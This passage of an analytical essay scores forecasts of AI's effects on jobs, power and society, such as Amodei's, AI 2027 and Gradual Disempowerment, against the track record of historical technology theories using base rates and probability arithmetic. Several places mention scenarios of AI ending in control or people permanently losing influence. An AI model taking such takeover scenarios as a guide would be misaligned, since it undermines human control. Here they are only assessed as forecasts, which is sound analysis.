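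Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan revised this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume superintelligence would follow. They still think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended tasks. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Under the scoring rules, this is a new claim dated November 2026, although the central mechanism has not changed.

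### The closest historical claims

Most of these claims resemble an earlier theorist's prediction. The last two columns of the table give the closest prediction and how it turned out.

| Claim, with its date and stated confidence | Kind | Closest historical claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI surpasses Nobel prize winners in most fields ("decent chance" by early 2028) | Capability | Simon: machines can do any work that people can do (1985) | Wrong |
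| Amodei: 50 to 100 years of biology in five to ten (after powerful AI; a guess) | Capability | Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about health (2000) | About half right, or fewer |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs go (2030; "could") | Trend | Leontief and Duchin: clerks fall to 11 per cent of workers (2000) | Partly right |
| *AI 2027*: AI takes over AI research and makes it 50 times as fast (2027; the most likely year) | Mechanism | Schumpeter: research in large firms makes innovation routine (1980) | Partly right |
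| *AI 2027*: China steals a leading American model (2027; one possible path) | Event | Burnham: Germany wins the war (1945) | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*: the race ends with AI in control unless people slow it down (soon after 2027; very uncertain) | End-state | Russell: extinction, barbarism or world government (2000) | Wrong |
| Kulveit and colleagues: institutions that don't need people stop serving them (no date; "substantial risk") | Mechanism | Veblen, in reverse: engineers can take over because industry needs them (1950) | Wrong |
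| Kulveit and colleagues: people permanently lose influence (no date; "substantial risk") | Power | Burnham: managers replace owners (1968) | Wrong |
| Trammell and Patel: nearly all income goes to owners (after full automation) | Trend | Triple Revolution: jobs stop being the main source of income (1984) | Wrong |
| Trammell and Patel: without heavy taxes, the richest end up owning almost everything (no date) | Power | Pinchot: without public control, electricity becomes a private monopoly (1935) | Partly right |
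| Narayanan and Kapoor: large social effects take decades (about 2045) | Mechanism | Ogburn: slow adoption leaves time to foresee effects (1970) | Partly right |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: people and organisations keep control (about 2045) | Power | Veblen: no takeover is near (1940) | Right, like the baseline |

Some of the matches are loose. The war Burnham forecast, for example, has little in common with a theft of software except that both are single events in a contest between great powers.

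Being needed did not put Veblen's engineers in charge, but it doesn't follow that people who are not needed can keep their influence. The example of retired people is mildly reassuring, because they do little paid work but vote in large numbers and receive generous benefits. However, workers have a reason to support those benefits, as they expect to retire one day. Oil states are a more worrying example, since governments that live on oil money rather than taxes are often undemocratic. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil.

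### How the forecasts about capabilities are doing

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) made the largest errors. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

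Superforecasters had also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. The larger of the two must therefore have had at least $50 billion. In *AI 2027* the leading company reaches $55 billion at the end of the year, so that forecast, which looked bold in April 2025, was probably too low.

Kokotajlo's group has graded its own scenario twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted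 85 per cent.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the pace had risen to 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures used. The largest errors were about people and governments. The AI Futures Project considers its forecast of AI's prominence in public opinion its biggest miss, although it suspects that it chose a poor survey question. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI companies' research under state direction, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario.

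Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, from 2021, has a similar pattern. He correctly predicted models that reason in written steps, $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, notes that he also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. This is only one forecaster, and he was right about export controls, which are a political development, but George Wise and others also found that forecasters predicted devices better than their effects.

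FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company, studied the *AI 2027* models before publication and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government action. A year later, its forecasters wrote that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality".

The group's current forecasts concern an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after the authors' estimates had lengthened during 2025. One of the group's methods is simple enough to reproduce. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, assume that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo puts *u* at 2 in mid-2026, the doubling time at five months and the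 threshold for an automated coder at 20. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.2,

and 4.2 × 5 is about 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. The result depends heavily on the first number. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, because a study by the evaluation group METR estimated a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. Starting from 1.04 requires 8.9 doublings and moves the date to early 2030. His higher figure draws partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed, and people may be poor judges of that.

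The annual State of AI Report has a longer record, mostly of forecasts for the year ahead. By its own grading, 33 of the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. That is a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if each partly right forecast counts as half. A good short-term record is some reason to take an author's longer-term forecasts seriously, but those require a different skill.

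These records include few predictions about society, because few AI forecasters have made any that are precise enough to grade. A 2026 review of methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence found that most predict capabilities and fewer address deployment or social change.

### Jobs and output so far

The evidence on young workers is the closest thing to an early test of Amodei's jobs forecast. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find widespread job losses in the workforce as a whole.

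The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (2026) that since late 2022, French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total employment in the exposed occupations has not visibly fallen. These findings are compatible because a company that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave. Statistics Canada, in research that Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring by much. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the market for new workers was weak generally.

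Timing makes the cause hard to identify. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates sharply and technology companies were starting to dismiss staff they had hired during the pandemic. Any of these could explain a fall in hiring from that date. The Canadian comparison helps because high interest rates should affect both exposed and unexposed jobs, though perhaps not equally. The American gap is large enough that AI is probably part of the explanation, but the 19 per cent figure is a difference between groups, not the share of jobs lost. Amodei's forecast of a loss of half by 2030 could still come true, but losses so far are well short of that.

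The effect on output is also small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying rise in share prices. The contribution is modest for such a large investment because companies import much of the equipment, and GDP counts only domestic production. Furman called the signs that AI was making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

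Narayanan and Kapoor would expect rapid progress in capabilities with small effects on the economy. But Amodei also allowed several years for companies to adopt AI, and in *AI 2027* the large economic effects begin only in 2027. Evidence up to December 2026 therefore counts against anyone who expected mass unemployment by then, but it is much less useful for deciding among these three accounts.

### What would count against each account

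Amodei's forecast of powerful AI will look doubtful if nothing fits his definition by about 2031. Models already meet one of his criteria, proving unsolved theorems, but he also requires them to match the best people in most other fields. His jobs forecast fails if entry-level office employment in 2030 is close to its 2025 level. His biology forecast can't be tested yet because its timeline starts only when powerful AI arrives, but there is a clear baseline for judging it. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, which would reduce them by 18 per cent over ten years, whereas Amodei thinks reductions of 95 per cent or more are possible.

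*AI 2027* gives the most precise dates. In its scenario, American share prices rise by 30 per cent during 2026 and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington by the end of the year, so readers can check both within weeks. The scenario also has AI becoming a superhuman programmer in March 2027. Missing that date would refute only the original timetable, since the authors already expect later dates. It would be a more serious failure if AI took over programming completely but AI research as a whole hardly sped up, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. New laws that slowed development would not count against the authors' current forecasts, which assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

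The main claims of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) and *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel) can't yet be tested, because people still do most of the world's paid work. *Gradual Disempowerment* would be wrong if AI did most of the work in several countries for a generation and governments there remained as responsive to voters as before. *Capital in the 22nd Century* would be wrong if machines could do nearly everything and workers still received about half of all income. It would not be refuted if governments prevented the concentration of wealth with heavy taxes on capital, because its prediction already makes an exception for that case.

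Narayanan and Kapoor gave no figure for slow change, so anyone scoring their prediction has to choose one. If American output per hour grew by 5 per cent a year for five years before 2035, mainly because of AI, that would be strong evidence that AI's effects would not take decades. Output per hour grew by nearly 3 per cent a year in the postwar boom, well below that threshold. Their claim about control would fail if large companies or governments came to depend on AI decisions that nobody in them could check or reverse.

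## How far the record applies to AI

The five historical verdict tables contain 56 claims from 20 theories of technology and society. Ten of the claims were right, 14 were partly right, 27 were wrong, and five were too vague to judge.

| Kind of claim | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Too vague | Right when the simple baseline was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
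| Trend | 5 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Mechanism | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Power | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Event | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| End-state | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 14 | 27 | 5 | 6 |

Of the 51 claims that were not vague, 10 were right, or about 20 per cent. Counting each partly right claim as half raises the figure to 33 per cent. Seven of the 51 matched the simple baseline's prediction, and four of those came true. Of the 44 that differed from the baseline, six were right, or 14 per cent.

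As Karl Popper's argument implied, end-state claims did badly and trend claims did better. Of the 13 mechanism claims, 8 were partly right. Theorists often noticed a real process but overrated it, as Joseph Schumpeter did with company laboratories.

No theory had more than one right claim, and every theory had at least one wrong one. More generous scoring would count four more claims as right and raise the total to 14 of 51, or 27 per cent. Schumpeter's claim about entrepreneurs would count if the deadline were 1965, and Herbert Simon's claim about full employment would count if it were 2000. Clark Kerr's claim about industrial conflict would count if only the number of strikes mattered, and Alvin Toffler's forecast of home working would count if the deadline were 2024.

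### From a count to a probability

A count this small gives only a rough idea of the base rate, the share of comparable claims that come true. Suppose a scorer finds that 2 claims out of 12 were right. The raw share is 17 per cent, but 12 claims could easily produce two successes if the true rate were 10 per cent, or 30. A standard method is to begin by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and then to adjust for the count. If *k* claims out of *n* were right, the estimate is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Here that gives

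(2 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2) = 21 per cent,

and there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies between roughly 5 and 45 per cent. The next table applies the same method to the pooled count, leaving out vague claims and treating partly right ones as failures.

| Kind of claim | Right | Estimated rate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 5 of 15 | 35% | 15–59% |
| Mechanism | 1 of 13 | 13% | 2–34% |
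| Power | 1 of 11 | 15% | 2–38% |
| End-state | 0 of 6 | 13% | 0–41% |
| All kinds | 10 of 51 | 21% | 11–33% |

The ranges overlap too much for the exact order of the kinds to be reliable. They are also too narrow, because the method treats each claim as a separate test when some are related. Thorstein Veblen and James Burnham made versions of the same forecast about technical experts, and John Perry Barlow's two claims about governments could hardly have had different results. If the 51 claims contain only as much information as 20 independent ones with the same success rate, the range for all 51 widens to roughly 8 to 42 per cent.

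No formula can correct for the choice of claims. The theories are famous, and the scorer picked the claims and set many of the deadlines after the results were known. This could have made the rate too high or too low. The studies that counted past predictions suggested a similar rate, between a fifth and two-fifths for precise structural claims, which is somewhat reassuring.

### A theory can be wrong while society changes

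If "right" means that all of a theory's main claims come true, none of the twenty theories was right, and the same formula gives the next one a chance of 1 ÷ 22, or about 5 per cent. This low figure is not a reason to expect a quiet future, because society can change a great deal even if a particular theory about how it will change is wrong.

The omissions suggest the opposite, because large changes happened even though the theories missed them. At least eighteen of the twenty theories left out a large change that was within their scope. Burnham and Schumpeter missed nuclear weapons, William Ogburn missed the baby boom, and Daniel Bell missed the movement of women into paid work. Omissions are easy to find if you look for them, so the number eighteen means little by itself, but these changes were large by any standard.

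Suppose ten accounts of AI each describe a different upheaval, at most one of which can happen, and each account has a 5 per cent chance of being right. The chance that one of them is right is then 50 per cent. If there is also a 40 per cent chance of an upheaval that nobody has described, the chance of no upheaval is only 10 per cent. In this example, a reader should doubt each account but still expect a great deal to change.

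The numbers are invented. We also can't infer from the omissions how likely AI is to cause an upheaval. Several of the largest omitted changes, such as the rise of cohabitation and the collapse of the Soviet Union, had little to do with the technology in question. The next few decades could also bring large changes in which AI plays only a small part.

### Claims that depend on one another

Most accounts of AI's effects are chains, like the argument that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. If a chain has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is

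0.7⁵ = 0.17, or 17 per cent.

A person who finds every step of an argument fairly convincing can still be much too confident in its conclusion. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimates a chance of about two-thirds that AI will change society on the scale of the industrial revolution by 2100. If it does, he thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that people will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he gives at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaces them will be able to build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the lowest of these figures gives about 17 per cent, so he can think each step at least as likely as not without expecting the final outcome.

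The calculation misleads if it uses the chance of each step on its own. Suppose each of the five steps is 70 per cent likely on its own, but largely for the same reason, so that once the first has happened, each of the others becomes 90 per cent likely. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or 46 per cent.

It also misleads when there are other routes to the same result. Three independent routes, each with a 17 per cent chance, would give about a 42 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A critic can make almost any forecast look absurd by dividing it into enough steps and ignoring the other routes. Advocates can hide a forecast's uncertainty by describing ten assumptions as one.

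### How evidence moves a base rate

A base rate is a starting point, and specific evidence should change it. A claim with a 20 per cent chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. If new evidence is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 4, which is a chance of 3 in 7, or 43 per cent. The same evidence would raise a 5 per cent chance to only 14 per cent.

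Dario Amodei has forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could go by 2030. A reader who starts at 20 per cent, and decides that the gap in young Americans' employment is three times as likely if he is right than if he is wrong, should move to 43 per cent. The French figures on hiring should raise that estimate much less, because both sets of figures begin in late 2022, when interest rates were rising, and a single cause could explain them both. Multiplying the odds by three again, which would give 69 per cent, would treat the two findings as independent.

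Rapid progress in AI's abilities counts strongly against people who expected a standstill, but it does little to decide between Amodei and writers who expect capable AI and slow social change, because both predicted that progress. The starting figure of 20 per cent also matters, and people disagree about what it should be.

### The choice of reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one. The pooled count groups accounts of AI with other grand theories of technology, but a forecaster could choose many other classes, which lead to very different answers.

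Karnofsky thinks there is a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance that any one century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation could last billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

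He replies that most of those centuries had few people and almost no technical progress, so the present one is already unusual. He gets back to about 1 in 1,000 by counting only the time in which people might plausibly begin to settle the galaxy. The starting figure has therefore changed by a factor of ten thousand without any evidence from AI systems. Raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 15 per cent still requires evidence that is about 176 times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong.

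Another class consists of the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build human-level AI. Forecasters can treat it like the old puzzle of someone who knows nothing about astronomy, has seen the sun rise every day so far, and wants to know how likely it is to rise tomorrow. By 2021 researchers had been trying for 65 years. The formula used above implies that the chance of another 15 years of failure was

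(65 + 1) ÷ (65 + 15 + 1) = 81 per cent,

which leaves 19 per cent for success by 2036. That is probably too high, because the same formula would have given the researchers of 1956 an even chance of succeeding in their first year. A report that Karnofsky summarises used a more cautious version and got 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Even on the cautious version, several decades of failure are weak evidence that the next few will also fail.

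The record of economic growth supports opposite forecasts depending on how far back one looks. Over the past two centuries the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year, with nothing like a jump to 30 per cent. Over ten thousand years growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that pattern puts it above 30 per cent a year by some time between 2043 and 2065. William Goode was wrong about the western family because he looked at too short a period, but a longer period is a better guide only if the same causes still operate.

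*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. Language models drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it.

### Reasons to treat AI as a new case

The most serious reason the record may not apply to AI concerns work. Forecasts of mass unemployment failed because people moved to tasks that machines did badly or less cheaply than people. If AI can do those tasks too, and cheaply enough, comparative advantage may no longer guarantee a living wage, and the old failures are much weaker evidence that the next forecast will fail.

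The history of horses shows that a pattern can hold for decades and then fail. In the nineteenth century, railways created more work for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses in the United States kept growing. By 1900, a prediction that machines would not replace horses would have had an excellent record. But the number of horses and mules in the country fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Because people can vote, own machines and retrain, this is a warning about relying on base rates, not a forecast for workers.

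AI may also act by itself. All eleven power claims in the count were about groups of people or their institutions, such as engineers, owners, parents and governments. None predicted that a machine would make decisions nobody could reverse. The low success rate of power claims is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI engineers will rule the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI systems could gain control. The count also could never include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

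Forecasts can also underestimate how fast AI will progress. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems, and OpenAI had published a proposed solution to one of the prize problems. Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work was at least forty years too early, while the researchers' forecast, on a narrower question, was about 28 years too late. Past overoptimism about machines is therefore a poor basis for correcting today's forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

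Karnofsky adds that forecasts about AI are more careful than past futurism. His essay on futurists' track record contrasts the casual remarks of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein with surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and with reports that took thousands of hours. Those reports gave probabilities instead of announcing what would happen, and the people who wrote them practised matching their stated confidence to their results. He concludes that if guesses made with very little effort did tolerably well, the careful forecasts deserve considerably more trust.

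He is right that stating a probability is an improvement. A forecaster who gives an outcome a 10 per cent chance tells readers that it probably won't happen, whereas Burnham told them that capitalism was finished. But careful work can't make a forecast more certain than the guesses it contains, and many AI forecasts depend heavily on one or two uncertain numbers. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin built by far the most careful model among the twenty theories, and they got one claim right, one partly right and one wrong. Sarma and colleagues also point out that too few long-range AI forecasts have reached their deadlines to show whether the forecasters' stated confidence is justified. The extra care is a reason to expect a success rate somewhat above the historical one, but nobody yet knows how far above.

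### Reasons to keep AI with past technologies

Earlier theorists also thought their own case was exceptional. "The Triple Revolution" argued in 1964 that automation by computer differed from industry as much as industry had differed from farming. Barlow believed the internet had created a place beyond the reach of any government. Both claims had serious reasons behind them, and contemporaries could not easily refute them. People who now call AI exceptional could still be right, but a persuasive list of differences between AI and earlier technologies is weak evidence for their view, because the theorists who failed had such lists too.

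The other reason is that institutions still set much of the pace. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes how societies absorbed steam, electricity and computing. Companies developed new products, engineers agreed on standards, regulators caught up with the harms, and jobs shifted towards what people still did best. The paper's test of whether AI belongs in this series is whether computing power, energy and data still limit it. They do, though growth can be limited and still be much faster than before. The paper's more general lesson, that institutions eventually absorb sudden changes, is hard to test because "eventually" could include the several decades in which factory workers went without compensation for their injuries.

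In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues use "technological determinism" to mean the belief that superintelligence will remove every such obstacle, and they give Amodei's compressed century of biology as an example. The label fits some AI executives better than it fits him, because his essay names obstacles that intelligence can't remove, such as the time cells take to grow. He and Kapoor's group disagree mostly about how many obstacles there are and how long they last.

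AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between when machines can do a job and when they are used to do it. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A gap of 69 years is hard to explain by slow adoption alone. Part of it probably comes from the survey's wording, since different wordings of the same idea shifted answers by ten to fifteen years. Both dates were also earlier than in the previous year's survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. Researchers who change their minds that much in a year can't know precisely how long the delay will be, but they are probably right that there will be one.

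The two sides could both be right about different claims. Past job forecasts failed because of the limits of machines, and those limits are moving. Past claims about who would gain power mostly failed because owners and politicians kept the final decision even when they needed someone else's skills. That reason still applies as long as people can refuse, replace or switch off the systems they use. So the historical rate seems to apply more strongly to claims about who will gain power from AI than to claims about what work will be left for people.

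### Fisher and Severini on assumptions about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over AI is mainly about history and secondarily about technology. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, from sceptics. Each position has a strong form, based on certainty or on the view that long-range prediction is impossible, and a weak form, based on likelihoods and models.

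They think both camps must answer three questions that science can't settle. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people would recognise it. The second is how much of the past a forecaster should use. The third is whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall, which depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles. On this, they cite economists' evidence that the output from a given amount of research has halved about every 13 years.

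The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years over the last question while using much of the same data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, in which progress keeps doubling, while Modis sees an S-curve, which starts the same way and then levels off. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period reaches 32 after five periods and 1,024 after ten. One that starts with the same growth but has a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31 after five periods and 506 after ten. The first five periods could support either curve, so a preference for one must rest on something other than those data.

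This argument is strong for the very long run but weaker for the next ten years, for which many claims have dates and measurements. The question about biology also matters less than Fisher and Severini suggest, because an employer can replace a clerk with software without knowing whether the software understands anything. AI could transform office work by reaching a certain level of skill at a low price, even if progress stopped there. So, despite what they say, a transformationalist may not have to show that technology will go on improving exponentially.

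Fisher and Severini's warning about expert opinion is more useful. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used surveys of researchers to estimate how soon human-level AI might arrive. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 per cent of the people approached responded, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' authors. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to answer. This weakens Karnofsky's appeal to surveys, although the much larger survey of 2024 erred in the opposite direction.

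### Henry Adams and the year 2025

Fisher and Severini trace the expectation of runaway progress back to the American historian Henry Adams. He noticed how fast coal output was doubling and believed human thought might also accelerate by a fixed law. He set out the calculation in a 1909 essay that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*.

Adams divided history into phases and supposed that each lasted for the square root of the number of years in the one before. A "mechanical" phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would therefore last √300, or about 17 years, and end in 1917. The next, which he called ethereal, would take only four more years, so thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran for another hundred years, the sums become

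√400 = 20 and √20 ≈ 4.5,

which puts the limit at about 2025.

That date is weak evidence that Adams foresaw AI. His main result was 1921, and he mentioned the later date to show how little an extra century would matter. His forecast is also too vague to be judged right or wrong, because it allowed for opposite outcomes. People might gain control of cosmic forces, or thought might settle into an "indefinitely long stationary period".

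A simpler fault is that the law's results depend on the unit of time, which should make no difference. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase lasts five years when calculated in months, instead of seventeen. Calculated in centuries, it lasts about 173 years. Modern projections are usually better made, but Adams shows that a forecaster can start with a real trend, apply respectable mathematics and get a precise but meaningless date.

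### Scoring the forecast of continuity

People who expect AI to change little, or slowly, are also making predictions, and the same rules apply to them. An early example is Modis, who in 2005 fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. He said this estimate was only notional, but it was wrong. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising.

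Todd gives more recent cases, from a panel that included superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public. Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours, succeeding four times out of five. AI reached that level by April.

| Forecast of slow or limited change | Kind | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis: internet use levels off at about 72 per cent | Trend | About 92 per cent in the United States | Wrong |
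| AI researchers: AI solves no famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054 | Capability | AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026 | Wrong |
| Most of the panel: AI needs until the end of 2026 to handle three-hour tasks | Capability | It did so by April | Wrong, too slow |
| Most of the panel: AI assists with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Trend | 5.7 per cent | Wrong, too low |
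| Most forecasters: no large effect on output or total employment by late 2026 | Trend | No large effect so far | Right, like the baseline |

Like the pooled count, this list is short and hand-picked, but it suggests that people who expected slow change have been wrong about AI's abilities, somewhat wrong about how fast people would adopt it, and right so far about the economy as a whole.

The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance". He was writing about tasks for which there is no good information on what the right result would be. A machine that solves a problem no mathematician could solve does not refute him, because a computer can check a proof. How well AI will do at management or design is still an open question.

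It is usually safe to predict that one institution will stay much the same, but not that a whole society will. Suppose twenty important social arrangements each have a 90 per cent chance of lasting thirty years in roughly their present form. About eighteen of them should last, but if they are independent, the chance that all twenty will is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The same arithmetic that weakens long chains of predictions about AI also weakens the prediction that nothing much will happen.

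Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor avoid most of this difficulty. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they object to treating AI as if it were a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, so a surprise would not refute their view. This makes it more plausible than a forecast of no change, but also harder to disprove. A fair test therefore has to use their more definite claims that the large effects will take decades and that people will stay in control.
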